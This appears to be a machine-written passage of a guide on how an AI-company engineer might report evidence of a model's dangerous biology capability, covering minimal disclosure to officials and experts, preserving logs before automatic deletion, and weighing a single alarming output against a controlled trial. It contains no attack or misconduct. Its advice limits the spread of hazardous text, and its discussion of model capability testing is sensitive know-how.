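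Explaining the biology to the official would put hazardous details in front of somebody who cannot judge them and may forward them to colleagues for help. The open layer gives the official enough to find a qualified expert, which is the only useful step the official can take, but the expert will need more to reach a conclusion. The least the engineer can add is the name of the task, followed by the trial plan and the marks, all given to the expert alone. The official needs only the expert's verdict. The engineer can suggest several suitable institutions and leave the choice of expert to the official.

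The engineer can also consult an expert before complaining to anyone. OAISIS (2024) announced a service called Third Opinion that lets AI staff question independent experts anonymously and without sharing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a 40-point gain among beginners on one laboratory task would normally count as significant. The answer would depend on how well the engineer described the trial, and an expert who did not know the task might reasonably say that it depends. Even so, the expert could find a flaw in the trial while the engineer still had time to correct the report.

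### If the records may disappear

An index is useless if the records are gone when an investigator asks for them. Records can be lost without any dishonesty. If the company's database automatically erases logs after 90 days, those from 2 March will disappear on 31 May, the day before the release decision. SB 53's five-year rule on keeping redacted material may not cover logs that were never part of a published document.

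Therefore, neither the open layer nor the index as drafted is enough. The smallest further disclosure that would be enough is a column in the index giving the date each record will be erased, with a request that the Attorney General order the company to preserve the records. The order should reach the company before any detailed questions, so that nobody has both a reason and an opportunity to delete the logs. In 2019, the inspector general sent his preservation notice together with his request for access, and he had already heard that White House staff were keeping the records of the call.

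Copies held elsewhere offer further protection. The contractor has its own copy of the marks, and a public web archive may have saved the safety preview. If the engineer's job includes access to the logs, the engineer could also check with a lawyer, then calculate a hash of each log and add it to the index. The hashes would reveal any later change to the logs but could not restore a deleted file.

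The engineer has a stronger case for an annex if the logs are about to disappear and no official will act. Even then, the annex need not contain a transcript. A list of the 80 run numbers, each marked as a success or a failure, would preserve the result and let an investigator compare it with the contractor's copy. Such a list is hard to fake convincingly and would be of no use to someone who wanted to misuse the capability.

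### If the claim rests on a single output

Now suppose there was no trial, and the engineer has seen the model give one alarming answer. This is much weaker evidence, because it does not show how often the model gives such answers. A model that does so only 5 per cent of the time could still do it on the first attempt. If the engineer read 1,000 answers, even an answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each time would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once. One answer also does not show that a beginner could use it, or that the same facts are not already on the internet.

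The engineer should therefore start with a smaller claim. If a company biologist has judged at least one of the model's answers to be accurate and dangerous, the engineer can report that as a fair reason for an inquiry. This evidence does not show that the model gives novices serious help, and claiming that it does would make the company's denial easy to believe.

Even the smaller claim needs more than the open layer, because the answer itself is the evidence. An investigator needs at least an index entry for the test run, and that may be enough. With it, the investigator can send one qualified expert to read the answer on the company's computer and report whether it is correct. The investigator can also require the company to run the same prompt 40 more times and report how many answers the expert considers dangerous. That would show how reliably the model gives the answer, but measuring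 how much the answer helps beginners would still take a trial.

If the company refuses access or has erased the run, and the engineer lawfully holds a copy, the annex may have to contain dangerous text. The engineer should include only the passage the judgement depends on. The prompt can be left out at first, because it would show a reader how to get the answer again. The expert may need it later if the answer is so good that the person who wrote the prompt might have supplied the crucial fact.
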